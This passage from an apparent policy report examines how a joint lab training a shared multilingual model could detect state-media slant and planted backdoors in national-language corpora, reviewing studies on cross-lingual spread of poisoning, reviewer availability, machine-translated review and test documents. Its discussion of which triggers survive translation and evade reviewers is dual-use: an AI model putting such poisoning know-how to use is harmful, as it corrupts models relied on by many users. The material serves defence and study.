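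Waight and colleagues found a similar gradient in their experiment, where training Llama 2 on Chinese state-scripted news made it more favourable to the Chinese government. The shift was largest in simplified Chinese, the script of the training articles, followed by traditional Chinese, Japanese and Korean. These three rank in the same order by how many tokens they share with simplified Chinese. Answers in English shifted too, although English shares few tokens with Chinese, so shared tokens are probably not the whole explanation.

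Commercial models show a lasting gap between languages. The same team asked GPT-3.5 political questions about China in Chinese and in English, and nine research assistants compared the answers without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time, against about 50% for questions on other subjects. When a model judged the answers instead, the gap was wider in larger models, at 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus.

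This suggests that much of a slant stays in its original language, even in capable models. But the comparison detects only differences between the two languages, so it would miss a slant that had reached both equally. Nobody outside the companies can check for such a slant by comparing these models with versions trained without state media.

### Why the results disagree

Model capability explains part of the disagreement over backdoors. He and colleagues found that backdoors spread between languages more in larger versions of BLOOM than in smaller ones, and more in GPT-4o than in GPT-3.5. Li and colleagues' findings of zero spread in small models fit that trend. Aya does not fit it, since this multilingual model is slightly larger than Gemma but showed almost no spread. Beniwal and colleagues attribute such differences to a model's design and the mix of languages in its pretraining, which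 a joint lab could not infer from the model's size.

Related languages are more exposed when the fault depends on shared words. That fits the results for Malay and Indonesian and for Chinese and Japanese, but it does not explain how poison in Spanish reached Hindi in Gemma or poison in Hindi reached German in Llama.

The type of trigger matters too, though the evidence conflicts. Wang and colleagues found that a fault tied to Tamil words did not carry over to English ones. Beniwal and colleagues wrote their letter-pair trigger in both Latin and Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, and success rates differed by less than one percentage point. A study by He and colleagues used a subject, sport, as the trigger, which can appear in any language and isn't tied to an alphabet. They planted it in French, and it worked almost perfectly across languages in GPT-4o.

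In a joint lab, clean text might weaken a backdoor triggered by a common subject such as sport. He and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on the poisoned language, so the model saw no clean examples about sport in other languages during that stage. A joint corpus would contain enormous numbers of them.

The experiments differ most from a joint lab in the stage of training. The studies that report the highest rates all poisoned small fine-tuning sets, where 1.7% to 20% of the examples were poisoned. A national-language corpus would be used mainly in pretraining, where 250 poisoned documents can be enough even though they are a tiny fraction of the text. Churina et al. and Waight et al. came closer, but they only continued the pretraining of finished models.

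Souly and colleagues and Godey and colleagues planted language-switching backdoors during pretraining and measured whether a trigger changed the language of the output. Neither team tested whether a trigger learned in one language would also work in another, so their results don't show that poison spreads between languages.

### The missing experiment

None of these teams planted a fault in a scarce language during the pretraining of a large model, the case that matters most to a joint lab. The closest to a scarce language in the 2025 study is Hindi, which has hundreds of millions of speakers. Beniwal and colleagues list less-resourced languages as future work, as do He and colleagues. Churina and colleagues tested spread from English to Russian, but a joint lab would worry about the opposite direction.

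Poison in a language with little training text could stay there or spread to others. A model may link such a language only loosely to the rest, as Gemma apparently did with Hindi. But these languages often borrow words and letters from larger neighbours, and capable models are getting better at connecting languages. The Bengali result in *GRPO Beyond English* shows that training in a language with less text can strongly affect other languages, although that training taught a reasoning skill, and a backdoor may not spread the same way.

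A joint lab could run the experiment itself by planting a backdoor that triggers a harmless behaviour, such as a switch to gibberish, in the national-language part of the data for a medium-sized pretraining run. It would then check for the behaviour in that language, in its closest relative and in English, before and after fine-tuning. The lab would also need to measure the backdoor's success rate in the poisoned language, to avoid mistaking a failed backdoor for one that did not spread, and the error rate of a clean model, to avoid mistaking ordinary errors for spread.

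### What a joint lab can assume

One working assumption is that slant has the strongest effect in the contributing state's language, a weaker effect in languages that share its script or vocabulary, and the weakest effect elsewhere. But if a minority in a neighbouring partner state speaks the same language, a slanted account of the border between the two countries would reach that partner's citizens directly. Partners whose languages are close to the contributing state's should be the first to check the model's answers in their languages.

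A lab should assume that a backdoor puts the whole model at risk. Even modest spread to other languages matters because most use of a shared model is in those languages. Suppose 1% of requests are in the national language and the trigger is equally common in every language. Out of 10,000 triggered requests, at Llama's average rates, the planted behaviour would appear in about 56 of the 100 in the national language and about 1,080 of the 9,900 in other languages.

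The count would be very different if only speakers of the national language ever used the trigger. The partners cannot rely on that, because they do not know what the trigger is, and whoever planted it can type it into a request in any language.

Evidence that poison stays within one language in one model is also poor evidence about other models, as the opposite results for Hindi in Gemma and Llama show. A lab that admits a corpus after tests on a small model should repeat the tests if it later uses the corpus to train a larger one, because poison has tended to spread more between languages in more capable models.

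## Finding out who else can read each corpus

A planted fault may spread beyond its own language, so before a joint lab picks reviewers or tools, it needs to know how many people who do not answer to the contributing state could read each corpus. That number varies widely. People in some twenty countries could read government reports in Spanish, but very few people outside Iceland could read reports in Icelandic.

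### Language exclusivity

A natural first measure is language exclusivity, the share of a language's speakers who live in the contributing state. If 48 million of a language's 50 million speakers live there, its exclusivity is 96%.

For the last of their six studies, Waight and colleagues wanted countries whose media would dominate the text available in their own language. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their official national language, according to Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages. These include Iceland, Estonia, Japan, Turkey, Vietnam, India (for Hindi) and Brazil (for Portuguese). The team studied China separately. About 71% of the world's Chinese speakers live on its mainland.

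The list leaves out many of the languages that would trouble a joint lab most. It covers only official national languages that detection software had found in Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. The team also dropped languages that GPT-4o handled unreliably, which it tested by having the model translate 108 prompts into each language and back. Ethnologue's 2026 edition covers more than 7,000 living languages, according to Our World in Data, and a great many of them are neither official nor common on the web. A lab would have to work out their exclusivity one at a time.

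Waight and colleagues used the 37 countries to test whether state control of the media shows up in commercial models' answers. They put about 134 questions per country to four models, in English and in the national language. The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in its own language favoured those in power more than the English answer did. For the countries with the freest press, the two languages differed little or tilted slightly the other way. The pattern held when the team repeated the comparison with GPT-5.5 and 38 countries, as they explain in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*.

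Every language in that study is exclusive, so the study cannot show that exclusivity itself matters. A smaller test by the same team varies it. They asked three models, in the main language of each of 59 countries, at what age a child should receive a given dose of a vaccine. The models mostly gave the American schedule whatever the language. Where a country's own schedule differed from the American one, GPT-4o gave the national answer about 8% of the time if the country had 60% of the language's speakers, and about 17% if it had 98%. This is only a correlation, and most of the countries had fairly exclusive languages. But it suggests that a state with a language nearly to itself has more influence, even on a subject where few governments have any reason to slant the text.

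Exclusivity has several faults as a guide to who can read a corpus. One is that it gives the share of speakers who live in the contributing state, while the lab needs to know how many people elsewhere can read the language. At 71% exclusivity, a language with a billion speakers has 290 million abroad, while a language with 400,000 speakers has 116,000.

It also depends on where linguists draw the line between languages. Danish, Norwegian and Swedish all pass the 70% test, although an educated Dane can read Norwegian without much trouble. Serbian passes too, and many Croats, Bosnians and Montenegrins could read it because they use much the same language under other names. These languages are hard to separate even with software. Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze (2024) built a program to sort text by language for *GlotCC*, a collection of web text in more than 1,000 languages. The program averaged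 0.991 in their own test, where 1 is perfect, but its lowest scores, between 0.72 and 0.76, were for Bosnian, Croatian and Montenegrin.

Speakers of closely related languages can add many outside readers. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), an audit of web datasets, relied on 51 volunteers who together could judge about 70 languages, partly because someone who knows one Slavic or Turkic language can often assess several others.

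### Grading a corpus by its readers

Exclusivity is a first filter. A more useful grade describes who the outside readers would be and what they would probably miss.

| Grade | Examples | Outside readers | What limits them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared with a rival state | Korean, Chinese, Persian | Very many, some of whom answer to the rival government | Their own government's interest in the verdict |
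| Large community abroad | Vietnamese, Armenian | Emigrants and their descendants | Weak reading skills, another dialect, or dated knowledge |
| Few readers elsewhere | Icelandic, Maltese | Scholars, translators and a small number of emigrants | Too few people for the amount of text |
| Meaning closed to outsiders | A police archive in a border dialect | Possibly many fluent people | They understand the words and miss the point |

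Korean is the clearest case of a language shared by rival states. If North Korea supplied a corpus, tens of millions of South Koreans could read it, including some who study the North's official language professionally. The South Korean government would also have an interest in finding fault with the corpus. The lab would have plenty of potential reviewers, but it would have to decide how far to trust them when putting together its review teams.

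Persian shows how a language label can change a corpus's grade. Iranians, Afghans and Tajiks use closely related forms of it, which Afghans call Dari and Tajiks call Tajik. Although the list of 37 gives Tajik as exclusive to Tajikistan, an educated reader from Tehran could follow much of a Tajik text once it was converted from Cyrillic to Arabic script, so the corpus is far less closed than the list suggests. Kargaran and colleagues instead merged Dari and Iranian Persian under a single label because the differences were small. That is sensible for sorting web pages, but a lab that used the same label to find reviewers might give an Afghan ministry's papers to an Iranian who reads them easily and does not recognise the offices or place names.

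Finding outside readers for a language with a large community abroad is harder than it looks. Armenian passes the 70% test and has long-established communities in France, Lebanon and the United States. But many of their members grew up with Western Armenian, while ministries in Armenia write in Eastern Armenian, and some younger members speak the language at home but don't read it comfortably.

Where few people outside the contributing state read the language, the lab should list them by name instead of estimating how many there are. The independent text available for comparison may also cover few subjects. In GlotCC, languages with fewer than 100 documents drew more than 40% of them from religious websites. A reader can learn almost nothing about how a border police force normally writes from Bible translations, though they are a fair guide to the language's grammar.

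The last grade applies to a body of text rather than a language, so a corpus can receive it whatever grade its language has. A state might supply newspapers that any emigrant could check and interrogation records in the same language that hardly any could. The lab should grade these separately even if they arrive in the same shipment, because otherwise the newspapers will make the records look reviewable.

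### Why one mark for fluency is not enough

A lab that records only whether each reader is fluent will overrate its coverage, because a fluent reader may not know the script, dialect, subject or current political usage of a corpus.

Hindi and Urdu speakers can usually hold a conversation with each other, but Hindi is written in Devanagari and Urdu in a form of the Arabic script, so someone who speaks both may read only one. Script can matter even within a language. In one dataset that Kreutzer and colleagues examined, all of the sampled text in ordinary Urdu script was usable, compared with 0.5% of the text labelled as Urdu in Latin letters. Nearly all of the text labelled as Latin-script Urdu was junk or in another language.

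The same volunteers did not know how to mark a sentence that was almost correct but in the wrong dialect, or one whose dialect they could not identify. Their form also had no category for sentences in the right language that sounded unnatural. The team recommends that future audits add categories for both dialect problems and unnatural sentences. The second is probably more important for a joint lab, since odd phrasing may be all that a careful reader notices about a poisoned document.

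Subject knowledge and familiarity with current political language are harder to test than reading ability. A lawyer who left the contributing state in 1995 may read its court records perfectly but not know that last year's official slogan contains a threat, or that a once harmless nickname is now an insult. A student who left last summer would recognize the insult but might not know what a normal warrant looks like.

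The following example uses invented figures to show how quickly the requirements can shrink a large community abroad. It starts from the language with 50 million speakers and 96% exclusivity.

| Requirement | Share who meet it | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Live outside the contributing state | 4% | 2,000,000 |
| Are adults who read the script comfortably | 40% | 800,000 |
| Know the border dialect | 5% | 40,000 |
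| Know how police and ministries write | 1% | 400 |
| Have kept up with political usage | 50% | 200 |
| Are willing, and have no ties to the state | 5% | 10 |

The multiplication treats the requirements as unrelated, but they are related. People who fled the border region may know both the dialect and the police jargon, so the true number could be several times higher. It could also be zero. The table cannot replace asking real people, but it shows why a separate entry for each skill is worth the paperwork. With separate entries, the lab can pair a dialect speaker who knows nothing about police records with a retired official who knows them well, instead of having to find ten people who can do everything.

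### What people can judge in a language they do not speak

Some checks need no fluent reader, and the audit by Kreutzer and colleagues indicates which ones. Volunteers from language-technology research took a random sample of 100 lines, or all the lines if there were fewer, from each of 205 corpora in five public web datasets. They concentrated on the smallest languages and on those for which they had found a proficient speaker. One person marked whether each line was in the right language, whether it was language at all and, where the dataset paired sentences with translations, whether the translation was correct.

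Fifteen of the 205 corpora had no usable text in the sample, and 87 had less than half usable. Those totals overstate the problem for a lab that receives text in a single language, because 67 of the 87 came from the three datasets of paired translations, where a mismatched pair counted as a failure. Of the 99 single-language corpora, 20 were less than half usable and 7 had nothing usable.

Many of the faults were obvious. In mC4, a dataset that developers had already used to train the model mT5, much of the "Hawaiian" text was in Twi, a language of Ghana, and much of the "Shona" was Kinyarwanda. Anyone who read Hawaiian would have spotted the Twi within a line or two. In JW300, a 2019 collection from the website of the Jehovah's Witnesses, 48 of the 417 language labels were for sign languages, but the text under them was in other languages, mostly English or Spanish. Kreutzer and colleagues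 write that most of the quality problems they found had gone unreported.

They attribute this partly to averaging. In the mC4 sample, 72% of the text was usable when every language counted equally, and 93% when languages were weighted by size. More than 63% of mC4's sentences come from eight large languages, all of nearly perfect quality. A joint lab that reported one quality figure for its whole corpus would hide a bad contribution in the same way, especially one that made up 1% of the text.

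The team also had people who did not know a language judge some of the same lines as the speakers. On ten languages in CCAligned, a dataset of sentences paired with English, they agreed with the speaker on whether a line was usable 79% of the time on average. Kreutzer and colleagues take this as strong evidence that people can make good judgments without being proficient in the language.

That seems fair for junk text, with one reservation. Agreement was 92% for Javanese, but only 5% of the Javanese sample was usable, so rejecting every line unread would have matched the speaker's judgments about 95% of the time. Agreement was 64% for Turkish. When volunteers had to choose among six categories instead of two, agreement fell to between 41% and 73%, depending on the language.

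These findings don't bear directly on deliberate corruption, because the volunteers judged whether text was in the right language and made sense. A scripted newspaper article would have passed, and a backdoor document written in clean prose probably would have too. The team suggests that a quick scan of 100 sentences can reveal major problems. That is true of junk text, but a random sample of 100 documents from the worked example's 2.6 million would have about a 1% chance of including any of 260 poisoned ones.

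Kargaran and colleagues could not find native speakers for most of the languages in GlotCC, so they chose 653 languages at random, opened up to 20 pages in each and looked for clues to the language: a language code in the web address or the page's hidden markup, a national flag, a contact address, or the language's name in the text. When a page had none, they searched the web for its sentences and looked at similar pages. On average, 93% of the text was in the expected language, and for at least half of the languages all of it was.

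The audit left out languages that the auditors could not identify, so the 93% covers only those that came with clues. The method also depends on clues that nobody had a reason to fake. A contributing state labels its own documents, so outsiders who used those labels to confirm the language would only be repeating the state's claim. The audit still suggests that a joint lab could start with an easy check that a corpus is in the language and dialect its contributor claims. This would catch honest mistakes and show the lab which readers to look for.

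### What it costs to read everything

Reading the worked example's 2.6 million documents at three minutes each would take 130,000 hours. That is about 74 years of work for one reader at 1,750 hours a year, or 81 years at 1,600.

Three minutes per document is only enough to read up to about 750 words at an ordinary pace, with no time to look anything up. In the 2021 audit, one native-speaking volunteer took less than two minutes to review 100 well-formed English sentences, while volunteers unfamiliar with a language sometimes took two hours over 100 lines, mostly on what the team calls detective work. If one document in a hundred needed an extra half-hour of checking, that would add 13,000 hours. Having two people read every document independently would take about 149 reader-years, not counting any checking.

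At a hypothetical wage of $25 an hour, one complete reading would cost $3.25 million, which several governments could share without much difficulty. The limit is the number of suitable readers. For a language with many outside readers, 150 of them would finish in about six months, but the ten who remain in the table above would need more than seven years.

The lab can reduce the reading by searching for sensitive subjects. If one document in a hundred deals with a border dispute, as in the earlier example, a word search could find most of those 26,000 documents, and one person could read them in about nine months. That reader would be in a good position to notice if every document took the same side. This shortcut works only for detecting slant, because someone planting a backdoor can put the trigger in a recipe or a football report, which a search for sensitive subjects would miss.

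## Reading through machine translation

When only ten suitable people outside the contributing state can read a corpus, the lab can use translated review, in which software translates the corpus into English for reviewers who do not know the original language. Analysts from any partner state can then take part. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) puts the average cost of translating a thousand passages of about 19 words each at $0.20. At that rate, translating the worked example's 2.6 million documents would cost about $20,000, compared with $3.25 million for one complete reading by people. The actual cost would be higher because text in a scarce language splits into more tokens, but it would probably still be small.

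Machine translation does not reduce the amount of text to read, so the lab still has to choose what people read. It also adds a risk, because a fault in the original may disappear in translation before any analyst sees it.

### The procedure

1. Choose a translation system and test it on the dialect and type of document in the corpus, not just on the language in general.
2. Translate every document and store each English sentence beside its original, so that anyone can trace an odd phrase back.
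3. Sort the translations by subject with software. Analysts then read all the documents on sensitive subjects and a random sample of the rest.
4. Send doubtful passages to fluent readers, with the original text and a specific question.
5. Mix test documents, which are harmless documents with a known planted fault, into the queue and count how many the analysts catch.

If analysts in the worked example read all 26,000 documents on the border dispute and 1% of the others, they would read about 52,000 documents. This would take 2,600 hours, or a month's work for 18 people. If they query one document in 50 and each query takes a fluent reader half an hour, the ten fluent readers would each have about 52 hours of work instead of more than seven years.

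The 1% sample is the weak point. If the corpus held 260 poisoned documents on ordinary subjects, the sample would probably contain two or three, with a 93% chance of at least one. But an analyst would still have to recognise the fault in the English translation.

### How good the translations are

Machine translation's language coverage has improved quickly. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), a project at Meta, presents translation models that accept more than 1,600 languages. By its measure, the number of languages that such models understand "sufficiently well" has doubled, from about 200 to over 400. The models are much better at translating out of low-resource languages than into them, and a reviewer needs translation out of them.

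However, the team's broadest test, which covered 1,560 languages, used Bible translations. A system that translates the Bible well may translate a border police report badly. Alastruey and colleagues also point out that large public text collections lean towards formal and religious writing, with little dialect or everyday speech.

Zouhar and colleagues tested much harder material. Between May and September 2026, 260 volunteers submitted passages that current systems translate badly, each with a correct translation and at least one rule that any good translation must satisfy. For an English sentence about two nurses who share the men's 100-metre record, the rule was that the Czech translation must not use the feminine word for nurse. The team accepted a passage only if at least eight of ten systems broke a rule and a second fluent contributor approved it. The collection has 3,456 passages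 in 109 languages, 73% of them to be translated into English.

The table gives scores out of 100 for three of the 29 systems, with human translations for comparison. The middle columns show ranges because six different AI models served as checkers and as judges. The last two columns show how 22 fluent raters scored a sample of 317 passages before and after they saw the rules.

| Translator | Passages that met every rule | General rating by AI judges | Fluent raters, before seeing the rules | Fluent raters, after seeing the rules |
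|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human contributor | 90–100 | 62–91 | 81 | 91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37–44 | 72–95 | 77 | 68 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 10–18 | 71–92 | 64 | 52 |
| Google Translate | 1–4 | 48–67 | 39 | 28 |

All six AI judges rated Gemini's translations above the human ones, although Gemini broke at least one rule in more than half the passages. Even fluent raters gave Gemini almost the same scores as the human translators until they knew what to look for. An analyst who sees only the English has far less information than either group.

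The team selected passages for difficulty, so ordinary translation quality is much better than these figures suggest. But difficult passages may represent a joint lab's situation better than average ones would, because a state that wanted to get a passage through review would also look for text that translators handle badly. The evidence is thinner for scarce languages, which account for only about a fifth of the collection's non-English entries.

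In a further test, Zouhar and colleagues gave the translating models the contributors' rules in advance. The average share of passages that met every rule rose from 7% to 90%, but only to 13% when the models had to write their own rules first. The models could mostly follow rules but could not work out which ones they needed. This suggests a good use for scarce fluent readers, who could write a rule for each euphemism or ambiguous name they know. The system could then apply those rules to all 2.6 million documents.

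For most scarce languages there is no such test. Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026), in *BYOL*, a Microsoft project on adding scarce languages to AI models, call it prohibitively expensive to build one for each language, and use round-trip translation instead. They translate English sentences into the language and back, then measure how closely the result matches the original. For a set of subject areas D, with N sentences in each, the score is

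(1/|D|) × Σ over subject areas [ (1/N) × Σ over sentences M(s, back(out(s))) ],

where "out" translates the sentence s into the language, "back" returns it to English, and M measures similarity. Their test set has 50 sentences in each of 25 subject areas, so that a system that is good on sport and bad on law cannot hide behind its average.

A high round-trip score can still mislead a joint lab. If a system has learned that the ministry's word for deportation means "relocation", it will turn "relocation" into that word and back again without apparent error. The test also starts from clean English sentences without dialect or police jargon.

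### Finding documents without knowing the language

IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency, addressed a closely related problem in its MATERIAL programme (Machine Translation for English Retrieval of Information in Any Language). Teams built software that takes a query in English and returns the matching documents from a collection in another language. According to *Cross-language Sentence Selection via Data Augmentation and Rationale Training* (2021), people judged which documents matched which queries in the programme's Somali, Swahili and Tagalog collections, so the teams could reliably check their results.

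Agarwal, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ranked Lists*, describe one team's system and its results in the programme's third phase. For each query, the score was

1 − (share of matching documents missed + 40 × share of non-matching documents returned),

averaged over all queries. The factor of 40 makes false alarms expensive. Returning 0.1% of the non-matching documents lowers the score by 0.04, as much as missing 4% of the matching ones. In a corpus of 2.6 million documents, 0.1% is about 2,600 irrelevant documents per query.

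On written text, the team scored 0.842 for Farsi, 0.785 for Kazakh and 0.850 for Georgian. A score of 0.850 means the system missed at most 15% of the matching documents on average. The team's scores on recorded speech were lower, between 0.719 and 0.795. Another team did better on written Kazakh, with 0.825.

This is good evidence that software can find documents on a known subject in languages with limited training data. Most of the queries were easy in one respect, because a matching document had to contain a translation of the query's words, such as "campaign" or "pet cat". Nobody had tried to hide the material. The scores also do not measure how well analysts who read only English would spot something odd in the documents the software returned.

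Agarwal and colleagues found that one translation is usually not enough, because a word may have several meanings and the translator has to choose one. They ran several differently built translation systems, recorded whether the search term appeared in each output, and combined the results into a probability. They also used software that matches English words to foreign sentences without translating the sentences. A joint lab could likewise search for "deportation" in three translations of each document.

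To score a whole document, the team calculated the probability that at least one of its sentences matched, which is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…,

where each p is the probability for one sentence. This suits a search for a single planted sentence, but it favours long documents. Forty sentences with a 1% chance each already give 33%, so a lab would have to allow for length or its analysts would read mostly long reports.

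### What comes through and what disappears

The subject of a document usually survives translation, as the MATERIAL results suggest. So does an explicit claim, such as a statement that a river has always belonged to one side. A general slant probably survives too, because it appears in thousands of documents and does not depend on any one word.

Even a correct translation can hide the meaning of euphemisms and allusions. If a ministry writes that villagers "accepted new housing" when soldiers removed them by force, a correct translation would not reveal the forced removal. An allusion, such as a line from a song that one ethnic group finds threatening, reads in translation as an ordinary sentence about a river or a horse. A better translation system would help only if it also took the history into account.

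Dialect causes errors of a more ordinary kind. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) reviews systems that translate text into English and then run an English filter for abusive language. This can work well because English filters are more mature, but the errors are worst for dialect, text that mixes languages, and languages that build long words from many parts. Translation software can also add or remove abuse. A border police archive may well contain both dialect and mixed languages.

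Readers can easily miss names in a machine translation. The translator may render a village's name as ordinary words, or spell one official's name in three ways, so that a search for any one spelling finds only some of the mentions.

Spelling oddities matter most for backdoors, because a trigger may look like a typing error, and a good translator tends to correct those. Translation may remove many triggers. When Graf and colleagues had a model paraphrase English web pages, the paraphrasing removed a meaningless trigger from more than nine in ten documents. They did not test translation, but a translator also writes new, fluent prose.

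Software can search the original text for odd strings without understanding the language. The lab can list every sequence of characters that appears in a few hundred of the state's documents and nowhere else in the corpus. In the worked example, the list would be long, because the other contributors supply so little text in the language that many ordinary dialect words would appear only in the state's documents. A fluent reader could still review the list far faster than the documents. The list would not reveal a trigger made of common words.

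*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that a lab could skip translation and have an AI model judge the originals directly. The researchers tested open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For each model, they calculated how its internal activations differ between harmful and harmless requests in English, then measured how much of that difference appeared when the requests were in one of the four languages.

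In almost every combination of model and language, less than 10% of it did, and in several the figure was negative. The exception was Swahili in a Llama model, at about 27%. The study concerns requests, not training documents, and larger models may do better. Still, a model that reliably recognises harmful content in English may not recognise it in Hausa.

### Who taught the translator

The lab uses translation to avoid depending on the contributing state, but the translator may itself have been trained on that state's text. In the worked example, a translator trained on the joint corpus would learn the language mostly from ministry prose. A system trained on the open web is not fully independent either, because state wording spreads well beyond government sites, as Waight and colleagues found in Chinese.

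The way developers build translators for languages with few translated texts can make this worse. Zamir and colleagues train a first model on the few texts that exist in both the language and English. That model translates more of the language's text into English, and the resulting pairs help train a second model for the opposite direction. The second model then produces more pairs for training the final translator into English. If the first texts came from a state's bilingual news agency, the agency's English wording for each sensitive term could pass through every stage.

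The operator of a translation system matters as much as its training. In *Lost in Translation*, Ruo, Knockel and Reichert (2024) examined five online translation services available in China, four from Chinese companies and one from Microsoft, and found over 10,000 automatic censorship rules. All five services applied such rules, so a user could receive a translation with sentences missing and no notice that they had been removed. A joint lab should therefore run the system on its own machines and check that each translation has about as many sentences as the original. The translation system could also contain a backdoor, like the models that Wang and colleagues poisoned.

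The text being translated can also mislead a language model used as a translator. But in the tests reported in *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation* (Miceli-Barone and Sun, 2024), commercial translation services and models specialised for translation resisted the attacks best.

One remedy is a second translator trained on separate data. The 0.3 billion outside tokens in the worked example amount to perhaps 200 million words. Zamir and colleagues class a language with between 5 million and 2 billion words of web text as low-resource, with enough text to adapt an existing model but not to build one from scratch. The second translator need not be large, since Alastruey and colleagues report that their specialised models of 1 to 8 billion parameters translate at least as well as a general model of 70 billion. It would probably be worse than the first translator,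 but it would be useful because it would make different mistakes.

The lab can then compare the two translations and send passages where they disagree to fluent readers. Suppose each system misses 30% of euphemisms. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss the same euphemism only 9% of the time. But the misses overlap, because both systems may have been trained on the same official phrases, and both will miss a euphemism that every newspaper uses. The comparison is best at catching problems specific to one system, including omissions and tampering.

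The choice of software for the comparison also matters. Zouhar and colleagues had six models rank translations, including their own, and five ranked their own output higher than the other models did. This bias was smaller when the models checked specific rules. The lab should use a third system for the comparison and ask it specific questions, such as whether both versions name the same people and places.

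Spot checks by people are still necessary, and the checkers need preparation. *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok* (2026) describes a test in which raters scored 50 sentences that a system had translated from English into Kokborok, a language of north-east India. Two trained raters agreed well, with a kappa of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For an untrained native speaker, the figure was only 0.13. With 50 sentences and one such speaker, this is slight evidence, but it fits the experience of other translation researchers. An emigrant who speaks the language perfectly may need a day's training and some graded examples before the lab can rely on their scores.

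### Measuring the misses with test documents

The lab uses test documents to measure how much the whole procedure misses, whatever the cause. Fluent speakers with no stake in the dispute write these documents to resemble the corpus and put one known fault in each. The lab runs them through the same translator as everything else, without telling the analysts which they are, and removes them all before training.

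Suppose that the speakers write 200 test documents and the analysts catch 120. The detection rate is 120 / 200 = 60%. Because 200 is only a sample, the lab should also calculate a 95% interval:

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 200) = 0.60 ± 0.068,

or about 53% to 67%. Four times as many test documents would halve the width of the interval.

The interval allows only for the luck of the draw among documents of this kind. It says nothing about faults that the writers did not think of. The single figure can also hide large differences between the kinds they did include. Suppose that the writers made 50 documents of each of four kinds:

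| Fault in the test document | Caught, out of 50 | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open false claim | 46 | 92% | 84–100% |
| A one-sided account | 41 | 82% | 71–93% |
| A euphemism or coded insult | 21 | 42% | 28–56% |
| An odd string that could be a trigger | 12 | 24% | 12–36% |

These invented results also give 120 out of 200. If the writers had made only false claims and one-sided accounts, the lab would have reported a detection rate of 87%, and if they had made only euphemisms and odd strings, 33%. The headline figure therefore depends on the mix of faults. A state that planned to corrupt the text would not use the same mix, and if it knew how translated review works, it would choose the faults that such review misses.

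For the same reason, the lab cannot rely on having many chances to find a fault. A backdoor needs many documents with the same fault, and if the translator erases it from one, it will probably erase it from the others. If three poisoned documents reached the analysts and each had a 60% chance of discovery, all three would therefore probably escape more often than the 6% of the time expected if those chances were independent.

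The lab can reduce some of these limits. It can ask for test documents from several writers who do not know each other, including someone from the border region and someone who has worked in a ministry. It can report a separate rate for each kind of fault and never an overall one. It should also keep test documents rare, because analysts who find one in every ten documents will read more suspiciously than usual, and the rate will come out too high.

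The writers can also diagnose the misses by reading the English versions of the 80 documents that the analysts passed. Suppose the fault had vanished from 55 and was still visible in 25. A better translator, or rules written by fluent readers, might recover some of the 55, while more training for the analysts could recover at most 25. The lab has to repeat the test whenever it changes its translator, since a new system will lose different things.

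### Training on the translation instead

If the lab already has an English translation, it could train the model on that instead of the original. Translation might destroy a planted fault even if nobody notices it. The nearest evidence is Graf and colleagues' paraphrasing test. They planted four kinds of poisoned text in English web pages, had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each page a paragraph at a time in the style of Wikipedia, and checked what was left of the poison.

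| Planted text | What they looked for afterwards | Share of documents that kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that one company or product is better than a rival | The claim | 65.3% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | The harmful content | 70.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Gibberish after a trigger | The trigger and the gibberish | 1.2% |
| Instructions repeated after a trigger | The repetition | 1.0% |

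In the second kind of poisoned text, most of the harmful content survived translation, but its link to the trigger usually did not. At that rate, about 17 of the 260 poisoned documents in the worked example would keep their trigger. That is far below the 100 that proved too few in Souly and colleagues' experiments, though those concerned a different behaviour. For 250 to keep their trigger, a state would need to plant about 3,700 documents. That is only 0.14% of its contribution, but it gives reviewers about fourteen times as many chances to find one. A trigger made of ordinary words, or a topic such as the sport trigger that He and colleagues planted, would probably survive translation as well as any claim does.

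For slant, the exchange could make things worse. A faithful translation might keep even more of the planted claims than paraphrasing did, because it is meant to preserve meaning. Slant learned from text in one language tends to be weaker in others, but training on a translation would put the claims directly into English, the language most users share. Contrary English documents would dilute the claims on a well-known subject, but perhaps not on a small border dispute that few people outside the region have written about.

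A model trained only on English translations would also lose much of the benefit the lab wanted from the text. Zamir and colleagues adapted existing models to Chichewa, the most widely used language of Malawi, and to Māori. Further training in each language raised average scores across 12 tests by about 12% over strong multilingual models, and their models with 4 billion parameters beat a general model nearly seven times as large. The gain came partly from text that speakers wrote and partly from English material that the team had translated into each language. A model trained only on English translations would have neither kind of text.

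People could still use such a model by translating their questions into English and its answers back. Zamir and colleagues recommend this for languages with under 5 million words of web text. In Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada, it raised accuracy by about 14% over asking the model directly. But every translation error affects the answer, and the state in the worked example has supplied almost 2 billion words, so its speakers would lose far more by relying on translation than Inuktitut speakers do. A government that joined to get a model that works in its language would have little reason to stay.

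If the lab trained on English translations of only the 26,000 documents about the border and kept the recipes and football reports in the original, it would be translating the wrong documents. Translation is most likely to remove odd strings, which could be in any recipe, and least likely to remove open claims, which are concentrated in the documents about the border.

Rewriting the text in its own language looks more promising. Zamir and colleagues had a large multilingual model rewrite all their training text to correct errors and improve its structure before training. Doing this to a national-language corpus would keep the language and might break up meaningless triggers, as paraphrasing did in English. The rewriting model would have to know the language well, so the lab would again have to ask whose text that model had learned from. Rewriting would also remove dialect and unusual phrasing,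 which are part of the value of the state's contribution and help a fluent reader notice that a document is false.

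## Review teams of mixed nationality

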